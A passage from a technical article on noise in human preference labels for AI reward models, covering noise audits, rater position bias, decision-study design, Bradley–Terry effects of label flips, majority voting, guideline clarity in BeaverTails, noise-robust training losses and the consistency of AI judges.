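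Dividing the raters' disagreement with themselves by their disagreement with one another gives the share due to occasion noise:

$$\frac{0.20}{0.28} = 71\%$$

The other 8 percentage points, or 29 per cent of the disagreement, come from stable differences. The table shows where they arise.

| Kind of pair | Number | Same rater disagrees | Two raters disagree | Stable differences | Share due to occasion noise |
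|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 80 | 11% | 12% | 1% | 92% |
| Near-tie | 40 | 46% | 48% | 2% | 96% |
| Open-ended request | 80 | 16% | 34% | 18% | 47% |
| All | 200 | 20% | 28% | 8% | 71% |

Raters disagree most on the near-ties, but hardly any of that disagreement is stable. The open-ended requests make up 40 per cent of the sample but account for 90 per cent of the stable disagreement (80 × 18 = 1,440 out of 200 × 8 = 1,600).

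The team therefore uses open-ended requests for the third round and picks the 40 on which raters disagreed most, at a rate of 50 per cent. It splits them at random into two sets of 20. Raters first judge one set again under the old instructions, and their disagreement falls to 46 per cent because the team chose these requests for their high disagreement, some of which was chance. The raters then read a new rule, "if both answers are complete, prefer the shorter", and judge the other set, where disagreement falls to 28 per cent.

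Without the comparison set, the team would have attributed a fall of 22 points to the new rule instead of about 18. Much of the disagreement that looked like lasting personal taste apparently came from uncertainty about what the project wanted. If raters still change their minds on 16 per cent of open-ended requests, about 12 of the remaining 28 points are stable differences between raters.

The audit also included 20 pairs with a known answer, which produced another 400 labels. Raters were right 93 per cent of the time overall, 97 per cent when the correct answer was longer and 89 per cent when it was shorter. This suggests that raters share a bias towards longer answers, which comparing them with one another might never reveal. But there were only ten pairs of each kind, so one or two hard questions could also explain the gap.

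### Finding a position lean

Because the software swapped the order of the answers, a rater who changed their choice picked the same position both times. In 242 of the 400 changes, the rater picked the first position twice, and in the other 158, the second position twice. If raters didn't favor either position, the two numbers would be about equal.

If $d$ is again the size of the lean, the share of repeats with two first choices minus the share with two second choices equals $2d$, so here

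$$d = \frac{242 - 158}{2 \times 2{,}000} = 0.021$$

The raters chose the first answer 52.1 per cent of the time, and this small lean came entirely from one of the ten. Nine raters chose the first answer exactly half the time, while the tenth chose it in 284 of 400 judgements, or 71 per cent. The tenth rater also changed 100 of 200 choices when the order of the answers was reversed, picking whichever answer came first both times in 92 of them.

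The tenth rater's lean of 21 points adds 2 × 0.21² = 8.8 percentage points to that rater's rate of self-disagreement, and 0.9 points to the average for all ten raters. Without this lean, the average would be 19.1 per cent, and the share due to occasion noise would be 68 per cent instead of 71. The rate of disagreement between raters needs no correction, because each rater saw the answers in an independently chosen order.

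### Estimation with a model

Counting works well when every rater has judged every pair twice. If some labels are missing, or the team wants to study several influences at once, it can fit a mixed-effects logistic model. Let $P_{ijt}$ be the probability that rater $j$ chooses answer A from pair $i$ on occasion $t$:

$$\ln\frac{P_{ijt}}{1-P_{ijt}} = c_i + s_{ij} + (b + l_j)\,z_{ijt}$$

The left side is the log odds of choosing A. The case effect $c_i$ is the general preference for A in that pair, and $s_{ij}$ is the rater's lasting departure from it. The variable $z_{ijt}$ is 1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second, so $b$ is the average bias towards the first answer and $l_j$ is the rater's departure from that average.

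The model is "mixed" because it treats $b$ as one fixed number and the other effects as random draws from bell curves. The software estimates the spread of each curve. A wide spread for $s_{ij}$ means large stable differences between raters. Occasion noise has no separate term because it is the randomness that remains in each choice once the model has set the probability.

The team can also add the difference in length between the two answers to the model, with a separate weight for each rater. This shows how much of the stable pattern noise comes from raters' differing tastes for length.

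The spreads are on a log-odds scale, so the team can't compare them directly with agreement rates. It should use the fitted model to simulate a second set of labels and count the disagreements. If the simulated rates are far from 28 and 20 per cent, the model fits badly. This can happen because raters form two opposing groups, which a single bell curve describes poorly, or because two yes-or-no labels from each rater on each pair are very little data for estimating $s_{ij}$.

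Messing compared a logistic model with a simpler linear one on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. Differences between questions accounted for about the same share of the variance in both, at 72.2 per cent in the linear model and 71.4 per cent in the logistic one. The share due to prompt wording more than doubled, from 2.7 per cent in the linear model to 6.1 per cent in the logistic one.

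### How certain are the results?

The ten raters and 200 pairs are both samples, so the team should resample both. A computer draws ten raters from the original ten, allowing repeats, and draws 200 pairs in the same way. It recalculates both disagreement rates and their ratio, then repeats this several thousand times. The range of the middle 95 per cent of the ratios is an approximate 95 per cent interval. If a draw includes the same rater twice, the calculation must not compare the two copies as if they were different people, because they would agree perfectly.

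Treating the 2,000 repeated judgements as independent would give the 20 per cent rate a standard error of only 0.9 points. But the tenth rater changed half of their choices, while the other nine changed 16.7 per cent on average. If ten raters are drawn with replacement, about 35 per cent of draws leave out the tenth rater, and the rate in those draws is around 16.7 per cent. In another 26 per cent, this rater appears at least twice and the rate is at least about 23 per cent. Even if the other nine all changed their choices at the same rate, the standard error from the choice of raters would be 3.3 points.

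### More raters or more pairs?

Once the team knows how large each source of variance is, it can predict how precise other designs would be. This is called a decision study in generalizability theory.

Suppose that answer A in every pair came from a new version of the assistant and answer B from the old one, and that the project wants to know how often raters prefer the new version. With $n_r$ raters, $n_p$ pairs and $n_t$ occasions, the variance of the estimated preference rate is

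$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma_{rc}^2}{n_r n_p} + \frac{\sigma_o^2}{n_r n_p n_t}$$

Here $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance in how much individual raters favour the new version overall, $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance between pairs, $\sigma_{rc}^2$ is squared stable pattern noise and $\sigma_o^2$ is squared occasion noise.

Most of the numbers here come from the worked audit. Half of the 20 per cent disagreement within raters gives $\sigma_o^2$ = 0.10, and half of the 8 points from stable differences gives $\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_{rc}^2$ = 0.04. If raters choose the new version half the time, the total variance of the labels is 0.25, so $\sigma_c^2$ is 0.11. If raters' overall preferences for the new version also have a standard deviation of 5 points, $\sigma_r^2$ is 0.0025 and $\sigma_{rc}^2$ is 0.0375. Each design below uses 4,000 labels.

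| Raters | Pairs | Occasions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 1 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 200 | 1 | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 400 | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 200 | 2 | 2.9 points |

Doubling the number of raters or the number of pairs halves the last two terms of the formula either way. The choice therefore depends on the first two, and more raters help more than more pairs when

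$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_r} > \frac{\sigma_c^2}{n_p}$$

With 10 raters, this happens above 440 pairs, so a project with that many raters should add pairs if it has 200 and add raters if it has 1,000. With three raters, the standard error could never fall below 2.9 points, however many pairs they judged.

Repeating the pairs on a second occasion is useful for separating occasion noise from stable differences, but it adds little precision. With 10 raters and 200 pairs, it lowers the standard error only from 2.95 to 2.90 points.

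Sadab and Sakhawat ran a decision study on their emoji scores to estimate what share of the variance in the models' average scores would reflect real differences between the models. With three raters and 290 sentences, the share was 0.336. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.8 would take 27 raters, and reaching 0.9 would take 70. With three raters, the share would stay below 0.8 even with 500,000 sentences.

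Messing recommends estimating the sources of variance in a small pilot before choosing the main design. In his safety test with AI judges, using three judges and three versions of the prompt instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Adding more prompts and eight repeats of every call cut it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost.

### Repeating fewer pairs

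Repeating only some of the pairs saves labels with the least loss of precision. If the invented project repeated 50 of its 200 pairs, it would need 2,500 labels instead of 4,000. Ignoring differences between raters, the standard error of the 20 per cent rate would double from 0.9 to 1.8 points, which is still less than the 3.3 points that come from having only ten raters. With the original 4,000 labels, the project could hire 16 raters and repeat a quarter of the pairs, which would probably be a better use of the money.

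The team should choose the repeated pairs at random, preferably with the same mix of factual questions, open-ended requests and near-ties as the full dataset. Repeating only disputed pairs would distort the estimated share of noise that is occasion noise.

The team can also use near-duplicate prompts instead of exact repeats, because raters are less likely to recognise them. But a change of wording can alter the judgement, as seems to have happened with the two requests about a nuclear reactor in PluriHarms. If a rater would choose A 70 per cent of the time with one wording and 80 per cent with the other, the change adds 0.1² = 0.01, or 1 percentage point, to their disagreement with themselves. The team can look for such shifts by comparing the average choices for the two wordings, but individual raters may shift in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

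### Inferring noise without repeats

Statistical models can also estimate noise from labels a project has already collected. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that raters belong to known groups and that each item has one correct label per group. On each item, a rater either gives their group's correct label or "spams", choosing by a personal habit unrelated to the item. The model jointly estimates the correct labels and how often each rater spams. Raters therefore look unreliable if they often disagree with the rest of their own group, but not if their whole group consistently disagrees with other groups.

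Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, gave five labels to each of 500 items. The correlation between the raters' estimated and true reliability was 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes a single correct label for everyone. Small groups need many more labels. Five labels per item were enough to recover 92 per cent of the correct labels for a group that made up 30 per cent of raters, but a group of 10 per cent would need more than 15 per item.

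The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used the cleaned labels to train models that predicted how raters of different ages, genders, races and education levels would judge politeness and offensiveness. These models predicted politeness better than models trained on raw labels or on labels from older methods, but did not differ significantly from them on offensiveness.

The simulations followed the model's own assumptions, so they don't show how well it works when members of the same group have lasting differences. Ivey and colleagues accept that real groups probably contain such differences, which the model would count as spam. Suppose the team in the worked audit had only the first round and put all ten raters in one group. If every pair were alike, the 28 per cent disagreement between raters would imply that they chose at random 34 per cent of the time. The 20 per cent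 disagreement within raters implies only 23 per cent. The gap comes from stable differences between raters, which a one-group model cannot distinguish from carelessness.

More rater groups would help if they matched the real differences between raters, but demographic groups explained little of that variance in Saakyan and colleagues' safety data. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping raters by how they label instead, though they did not test this. A model of this kind can help clean an existing data set, but the project would need raters to repeat some of their own judgements to find out how much of its "spam" is really occasion noise.

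### Earlier audits of labelled data

Researchers have used the term "noise audit" for studies that measure different things. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, examined tweets, news articles and Reddit comments that raters had labelled with moral themes such as care, fairness and loyalty. Their first measure was entropy, which shows how evenly the labels for one text are spread:

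$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_l p_l \log p_l$$

Here $p_l$ is the share of the text's labels that are theme $l$. Entropy is zero when every rater picks the same theme and highest when each picks a different one.

Their second measure, the silhouette coefficient, applies to a single label. A language model turns every text into a point in space, with similar texts close together. If $a$ is the text's average distance from other texts with the same label and $b$ is its average distance from texts with the nearest other label, then

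$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A low value means that the text resembles texts with a different label, and Mokhberian and colleagues treat this as a sign of error.

Removing the labels with the lowest silhouette values improved predictions of the majority label on all three data sets. Removing the texts with the highest entropy clearly helped only on the tweets. Many passages in the news data had a label from only one rater, so their entropy was zero even if that label was wrong. Mokhberian and colleagues removed the suspect data before they split each data set into training and test portions. This took difficult cases out of the test portions too, so the models may have scored higher partly because the test was easier.

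Neither entropy nor the silhouette coefficient separates level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise. A text on which raters split seven to three has the same entropy whether they hold firm views or choose differently every day. Entropy does not depend on who gave which label, so it cannot show that one rater is harsher than another. The silhouette coefficient is the same for every rater who gives the same label to the same text. A low coefficient may result from a momentary slip or a considered minority view, so deleting low-scoring labels removes both.

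*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* follows the book more closely. Six raters, three of whom were researchers on the study, judged 2,379 everyday statements and answers in a crossed design. On the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, 244 people rated 2,000 sentences as plausible or implausible, with five labels per sentence. Nobody saw the same sentence twice, so this audit can't isolate occasion noise either.

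The paper defines level noise as the book does, as the standard deviation of the raters' average labels, but it defines "pattern noise" differently. One version is the standard deviation of the average labels for different prompts. If all raters agree that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not, this measure comes to 0.49 even though there is no noise. The paper notes this problem and proposes a second version, which measures how much disagreement varies from prompt to prompt. But if raters split evenly on every prompt, the second version is zero despite the heavy disagreement. When every rater has judged every prompt, the paper's "residual" is the closest quantity to the book's pattern noise.

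### Cost and limits

Including the pairs with known answers and the third round, the worked audit uses 4,800 labels. At three minutes each, that is 240 hours, or 24 hours per rater. This may be too much for a small project, but it is a small share of the labelling in a large one. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, contains over 40,000 samples with at least three labels each, and 4,800 labels would be about 4 per cent of its total labels.

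Raters in an audit may also take more care than usual if they know that someone is studying them, or less if they think their answers won't be used. The team can reduce both problems by mixing the audit pairs into ordinary work at normal pay, though it should still tell raters that the project sometimes repeats pairs for research. The results also apply only to the guidelines, requests and answers in the sample. If a new model produces answers that are closer in quality, raters may change their minds more often, and the team will need to repeat at least part of the audit.

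A noise audit measures variability, not bias. Pairs with a known answer can reveal some shared errors, but only the kinds the team thought to include. Such pairs are also of little use for open-ended requests, which may have no correct answer.

The audit also cannot show whether the stable differences are legitimate. In the worked example, the raters' role determines whether the 18 points of stable differences on open-ended requests count as error.

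## What each kind of noise does to a reward model, and what reduces it

Random slips and lasting differences between raters can lower agreement by the same amount, but they affect a reward model differently. Slips make its scores less precise, which more labels can largely correct. When raters have lasting differences, the model combines their preferences into a single score that may suit neither side, and more labels only make that score more precise.

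### Random flips shrink the gaps between scores

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability $P$ that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. It also works in reverse:

$$ r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In Yan and colleagues' formulation, it minimises the sum of $-\ln P$ over all labels, where $P$ is the probability the model gives the rater's choice. If 88 per cent of the labels for a pair favour A, the sum is smallest when the model also gives A an 88 per cent chance, which means a score gap of 2. The model therefore learns the size of a gap from how often the labels contradict one another.

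Now suppose that raters record the opposite of their preference with probability $e$, whichever answer they prefer. A label favours A if the rater prefers A and does not slip, or prefers B and does:

$$P' = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

This moves every preference towards 50 per cent. With a flip rate of 10 per cent, the gaps change as follows:

| True gap | Raters who prefer A | Labels that favour A | Gap the model learns |
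|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 2.05 |

As long as $e$ is below 50 per cent, the preferred answer in each pair keeps its majority. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the order of the scores also stays the same.

When a project compares only some pairs of responses, the model can rank them in the wrong order, because large gaps shrink the most. Suppose A is 4 points better than C, and the project compares the two directly. The model learns a gap of 2.05. B is only 3.8 points better than C, but instead of comparing them directly, the project compares each with D, which lies halfway between them. Each gap of 1.9 points shrinks to 1.36, so the model places B 2.72 points above C and ahead of A.

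Flips also make each label less informative. When preferences are weak, a label carries $(1-2e)^2$ times as much information as it would without flips, where $e$ is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 10 per cent, each label carries 64 per cent as much information, so the project needs about 1.6 times as many labels for the same precision.

### When some pairs have more flips than others

Uneven flip rates can reverse the ranking of two answers even if raters are equally likely to slip in either direction. Suppose raters compare each of two good answers with the same poor one. Answer A is a correct proof, which 95 per cent of raters would prefer to the poor answer if they made no slips. Answer B is a pleasant summary, which 75 per cent would prefer. Proofs are hard to check, so raters flip 30 per cent of the labels for A but only 5 per cent of those for B.

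A then wins 68 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 72.5 per cent. Without slips, the model would have scored A 2.9 points above the poor answer and B 1.1 points above it. With slips, the gaps are 0.75 and 0.97. The model now scores B, the summary, above A, the proof, because it has learnt to favour answers that are easy to judge.

Errors that raters share do more damage, because they train the model to reward the wrong feature. In the worked audit, raters chose the correct answer 97 per cent of the time when it was longer and 89 per cent when it was shorter, which correspond to reward gaps of 3.5 and 2.1 points. A model can fit both by giving 2.8 points for being correct, then adding 0.7 if the correct answer is longer or subtracting 0.7 if it is shorter. It will then predict that raters choose the longer of two equally correct answers 67 per cent of the time, and collecting more labels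 from the same raters won't correct this.

### A ceiling on measured accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model on labels held back from training. Slips limit how well any model can do on this test, because nothing in the prompt or the answers predicts a random slip. If slips at a rate of 16.4 per cent explain all the disagreement among InstructGPT's screened raters, no model can match more than 83.6 per cent of those raters' individual labels.

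If a model picks the better answer in a share $a$ of pairs, the share of labels it matches is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{m-e}{1-2e}$$

InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4 per cent of labels, which would then mean that they picked the better answer in (0.724 − 0.164)/0.672 = 83 per cent of pairs. By the same formula, a 3-point difference in real accuracy between two models appears as only 2 points on the test.

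If raters' preferences have a lasting split of 84 to 16, the same ceiling applies to a model given only the prompt and the answers. A model also given the identity of the rater behind each label could exceed it, because a rater's lasting preferences are predictable. The rater's identity would not help with random slips if all raters slip equally often.

Removing all noise would not guarantee a good reward model. Yan and colleagues tested this with eight prompts, eight answers and an imaginary rater who never made a mistake. For each prompt, they compared the right answer with two others chosen at random. The reward model's scores were still clearly wrong. They attributed this to gaps in the comparisons and disturbances in training.

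### Lasting differences merge into one score

In *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell study factors that affect labels but are missing from the training data, such as who the rater was or which criterion they applied. They prove that ordinary preference learning combines these labels by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how many alternatives it beats.

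In the hamster example, 70 per cent of raters prefer answer A, the plain truth, and 30 per cent prefer answer B, the story about the farm. The labels give A a lead of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points. But suppose the 70 per cent think A is 1 point better, while the 30 per cent think it is 5 points worse. If we can add up points from different people, B is better by an average of 0.8 points (0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1). The labels do not record how much each rater cares, so the model still scores A higher.

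The result also depends on which other answers are in the data. The project might add two evasive answers, such as telling the child to ask again later. Everyone likes these less than B, but the 30 per cent still prefer them to the blunt truth of A. If the project compares all pairs equally often, A wins 70 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 77 per cent (the average of 30, 100 and 100). The reward model now gives B the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

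Raters could exploit this by pretending to dislike A more than they do. If the 30 per cent had ranked A above the evasive answers, A would have won 90 per cent of its comparisons and stayed in front, so ranking it below them helps B. *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on this research, mentions this incentive, and also says that the learnt scores keep the right order in some circumstances.

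The remedy in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range is a warning to developers that something outside the data affects the verdict, but it doesn't show whether a particular user belongs to the 70 per cent or the 30.

### How a narrow lead removes acceptable answers

Training the assistant can turn a modest lead in the scores into near-total dominance. The usual objective, which Yan and colleagues also set out, rewards high scores but subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model. A number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible result under this objective is

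$$\frac{\text{new chance of A}}{\text{new chance of B}} = \frac{\text{old chance of A}}{\text{old chance of B}} \times \exp\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the original model gave both hamster answers equally often, and the score gap is 0.85. With $\beta = 1$, the assistant gives answer A 70 per cent of the time and answer B 30 per cent, the same split as the raters' choices. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A about 4,800 times for every time it gives B, the answer the minority preferred.

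Chua and colleagues looked for answers that would be lost in this way. In one of their Malaysian examples, about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted practical advice on corporate life. Two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business habits, but a target that keeps only the most accepted answer would drop it.

Across 107 prompts, the first of the three answers came top in 57 and the third in only 14. Yet the third had majority support in 73 prompts, nearly as many as the first answer's 79. Tie-breaking may explain part of the first answer's lead, because 44 prompts had no single winner and a rule that picks the first answer listed would favour it. Chua and colleagues also counted votes without training a reward model. A reward model would have given similar scores to answers that raters accepted about equally often. How many of those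 answers an assistant would then stop giving depends on $\beta$.

The question format let raters accept more than one answer, and they did so in 225 of 321 cases. If they had been forced to choose a single winner, the labels would not have shown whether they found the loser nearly as good or unacceptable.

### Decision hygiene

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use "decision hygiene" to mean routines that reduce noise without anyone knowing which errors they prevent, much as washing your hands protects you from germs you never identify. They recommend breaking a judgement into parts, collecting independent judgements before combining them, comparing cases instead of scoring each one alone, and waiting until the end to form an overall impression.

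They also say that the goal of judgement is accuracy, not individual expression. This principle suits raters who apply the designers' policy or report facts, but not raters whose own opinions the project wants. The table shows what the routines can do about each kind of error in preference data.

| Kind of error | Effect on a reward model | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise in ratings | Answers scored by harsh raters look worse | Have the same rater score both answers, or subtract each rater's average |
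| Level noise in choices | A lean towards the first answer cancels out if the order is random | Shuffle the answers |
| Occasion noise | Score gaps shrink | Collect more labels or combine several raters' labels |
| Stable pattern noise | Opposing views merge into one score | Clarify the guidelines if raters misunderstood them, otherwise model the differences |
| Shared bias | The model rewards the wrong feature | Test with known answers and change the instructions |

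Level noise matters most when different people score the two answers. In the worked example with scores out of ten, it was 1.4 points. If two raters drawn at random from a large pool with that much level noise each score one answer, the difference in their harshness alone makes the gap between the scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points.

### Majority votes

Suppose three raters judge each pair and slip independently 16.4 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong if two or three of them slip:

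$$3e^2(1-e)+e^3 = 0.0675 + 0.0044 = 0.0719$$

If raters err independently, using the majority label from three raters instead of a single rater's label reduces the error rate from 16.4 to about 7.2 per cent. With five raters it would be 3.4 per cent. In the OpenAI summary project, majority labels matched the researchers' choices 5 percentage points more often than single labels did.

A majority vote helps much less when raters really disagree. If 83.6 per cent of raters firmly prefer one answer and 16.4 per cent the other, a majority vote of three raters picks the larger group's answer 92.8 per cent of the time, leaving the minority's answer with only 7.2 per cent of the labels. The gap the model learns grows from 1.6 to 2.6 points, which overstates how one-sided opinion is. When the split is close, the verdict also depends on who happens to be on the panel, as with the changed harm verdicts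 in PluriHarms.

Voting may not be the best use of labels even when all the errors are random. With 3,000 labels, a developer can label 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. By the formula for information in weak preferences, the single labels are worth about 1,350 error-free labels, and the majority labels about 730. This assumes that extra pairs cost nothing to produce. Majority labels are more useful in a test set, where the developer needs a reliable label for each pair.

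### Clearer guidelines in BeaverTails

*BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the largest reported gains from clearer instructions. Raters judged whether an answer to a provocative question was safe, then ranked several answers by helpfulness and by harmlessness. A labelling company supplied about 70 raters, chosen from about 200 with a test that required 90 per cent agreement with the researchers' answers.

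Even so, the researchers rejected every batch in the first two weeks. They disagreed with the raters about whether a false answer is harmful and how an assistant should discuss subjects such as gun control. The researchers then replaced the single judgement of safety with separate questions about 14 kinds of harm. Over two months, the raters' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70 per cent to 88–92 per cent. Ji and colleagues credit much of the gain to the separate questions, which they say helped raters in "understanding our intentions".

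Some of the gain probably came from removing confusion, since a rater who has to consider privacy, violence and self-harm one by one is less likely to overlook one of them. But the guidelines also contained policies that informed people can disagree about. They classed a false account of the events of 6 January as safe because it did not concern personal safety, law or morality, and they classed strong opinions on controversial subjects as unsafe. A rater who learnt to apply these rules may have replaced her own view with the designers' rather than corrected a mistake.

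That is an improvement either way if the raters stand in for the designers, but the same training would have damaged labels meant to show what the public considers harmful. Ji and colleagues saw some of this risk and did not demand complete agreement, partly because doing so might introduce more of the research team's biases.

The 88–92 per cent also overstates how often raters agreed with one another. The labelling company checked each batch against the researchers' standards before the researchers sampled it. In the finished data, raters agreed with one another on 81.7 per cent of safety labels, 62.4 per cent of helpfulness preferences and 60.9 per cent of harmlessness preferences. The safety figure fits the gain well, since two raters who each match the researchers 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, agree on 82 per cent of labels. By the same calculation, raters who agreed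 on 62.4 and 60.9 per cent of preferences would each match a common standard only about 75 and 73 per cent of the time. The separate questions may have clarified what counted as unsafe but not which of two answers was better.

The two-stage process followed the advice to break a judgement into parts, but it made the second stage less independent of the first. Raters saw the safety labels from the first stage before they ranked the answers, and the rules required every safe answer to rank above every unsafe one. A wrong safety label could therefore affect several rankings unless a rater noticed and flagged it.

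### Training methods that allow for noise

Developers can also keep the labels as they are and change the training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model. Let $L$ be the usual loss for a label, meaning the penalty that training tries to reduce, and $L_{\text{rev}}$ the loss for the same label reversed. The corrected loss is

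$$\frac{(1-e)L - eL_{\text{rev}}}{1-2e}$$

With a flip rate of 16.4 per cent, the corrected loss for each label is 1.24 times the loss for the label as recorded minus 0.24 times the loss for the reversed label. Averaged over many labels, the corrected loss is what it would have been without flips. At a flip rate of 50 per cent, the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information about the true preference. The guide puts most real flip rates between 5 and 20 per cent.

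The correction depends on an accurate estimate of $e$. In the worked audit, the estimated flip rate is 16.8 per cent when based on disagreement between raters, but only 11.3 per cent when based on repeated judgements. A developer who used the higher figure would treat lasting differences between raters as slips and exaggerate the majority's preferences.

A single flip rate would also fit the audit's pairs badly. The rates estimated from repeated judgements are about 6 per cent for factual questions, 9 per cent for open-ended requests and 36 per cent for near-ties. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) allows the flip rate to differ from pair to pair, unlike earlier methods that use one setting for all labels. However, one label per pair is not enough to distinguish a near-tie from a clear preference with a high flip rate, so the model has to infer the difference from other pairs or the project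 has to collect repeated judgements.

Another method does not need the flip rate at all. It uses a symmetric loss, for which $L + L_{\text{rev}}$ is always the same constant $K$. With flips, the average loss becomes

$$(1-e)L + e(K-L) = (1-2e)L + eK$$

The scores that minimise this also minimise $L$, so random flips do not change the best solution if their rate is the same everywhere and below one half. The usual Bradley–Terry loss is not symmetric. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) applies symmetric losses to reward models. One of its experiments uses pairs of handwritten digits, where the higher digit has the higher reward, so the better option is always known, unlike in most pairs of AI answers.

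None of these corrections is designed for legitimate disagreement. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that models should train on the full spread of labels instead of the majority verdict, because persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity. If seven of ten raters choose A, the training target becomes 70 per cent A instead of just "A". This preserves the minority's view, but also any slips. It also needs many raters, because with only three, the recorded share in this example would have a standard error of 26 percentage points.

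For a Bradley–Terry reward model, a 70 per cent target and ten separate labels split seven to three give the same average loss, but they may lead to different models in practice. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares the two ways of presenting labels while keeping the spread fixed, and finds that training settles in different regions of the solution space.

Even when the target is spread out, the model still gives each answer a single score. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares ordinary and majority-vote reward models with models that predict an average score and a spread for each answer. The spread is hard to learn from choices, because if the answer with the higher randomly drawn score always wins, doubling every average and every spread leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. The paper's own method adds two reference points, called anchors,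 to such a model.

A bell curve also poorly describes raters split into two opposing camps, because it has only one peak. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that draws many possible scores for an answer, so its predictions can have several peaks. In HelpSteer2 data with several ratings per answer, separate peaks were more common where raters disagreed more. Two peaks may indicate two camps, but an error that half the raters overlooked would also produce them.

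When raters compare only two answers at a time, their choices can completely hide disagreement between groups. If half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50 to 50, just as it would if all the raters chose at random. If they pick the best of the three instead, nobody in either group picks B, while a third of random raters would. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, criticise the usual reliance on two-way choices and argue that three-way preferences are necessary.

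### Noise in AI raters

Many projects now use language models as raters, partly because they cost less, but these raters are noisy too. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each and score every answer 50 times. On average, 13.6 per cent of a model's choices differed from its most common verdict on the pair. Variation among scores for the same question made up 44.7 per cent of the total variance in scores, and Yagubyan attributes this to random variation in the models.

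That percentage would probably be much lower for ordinary data. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similarly good answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so there was little real variation to detect. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If answer quality had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would make up only about 8 per cent of the variance.

Repeating the question helped less than one might expect from the formula for majority votes. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6 per cent of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent required 11. Most of the inconsistency came from about half of the questions, where 23.6 per cent of choices on average went against the most common verdict, compared with 2.9 per cent on the rest. Temperature controls random variation in a model's output, and setting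 it to zero cut the rate of minority choices from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for one model and from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for the other.

Consistent AI raters can still disagree with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models scored 300 answers three times each. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3 per cent of answers, and the other for 92.3 per cent. But their scores correlated only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters, and were too high by 23 and 10 points out of 100. Asking the two models again would not have corrected these errors. GPT-2, a small, old model, wrote the answers, so the result may not apply to answers from better models.

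Using several different models removes more noise, though not all of it. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34.4 per cent of the variance in scores came from differences between the calls. Another 33.4 per cent came from some models scoring higher or lower overall, which corresponds to level noise. The remaining 32.2 per cent came from models reacting differently to particular calls, which corresponds to pattern noise.

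Averaging seven models' scores raises the share of variance due to differences between calls to about 79 per cent. The share rises to about 88 per cent if the scores are used only to rank the calls, because level noise does not affect the ranking. Clearer instructions did not make the models agree more. Their rankings agreed least on the one measure for which the prompt gave an explicit counting rule, with an average correlation of 0.23. Newer models disagreed less, but still substantially.

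Averaging does not remove errors that AI raters share. Tiwari's two models had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, well above either model's correlation with people. This could mean that they make similar mistakes. If so, a panel of such models would repeat those mistakes and make them look more certain. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, a group of AI raters matched domain experts about 64 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for human raters.

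*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the average human score more closely than individual people agreed with the average of the others. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.583 for o3 and 0.320 for individual people. The benchmark tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions. For the comparison, 468 people scored 900 answers, with about five scores per answer.

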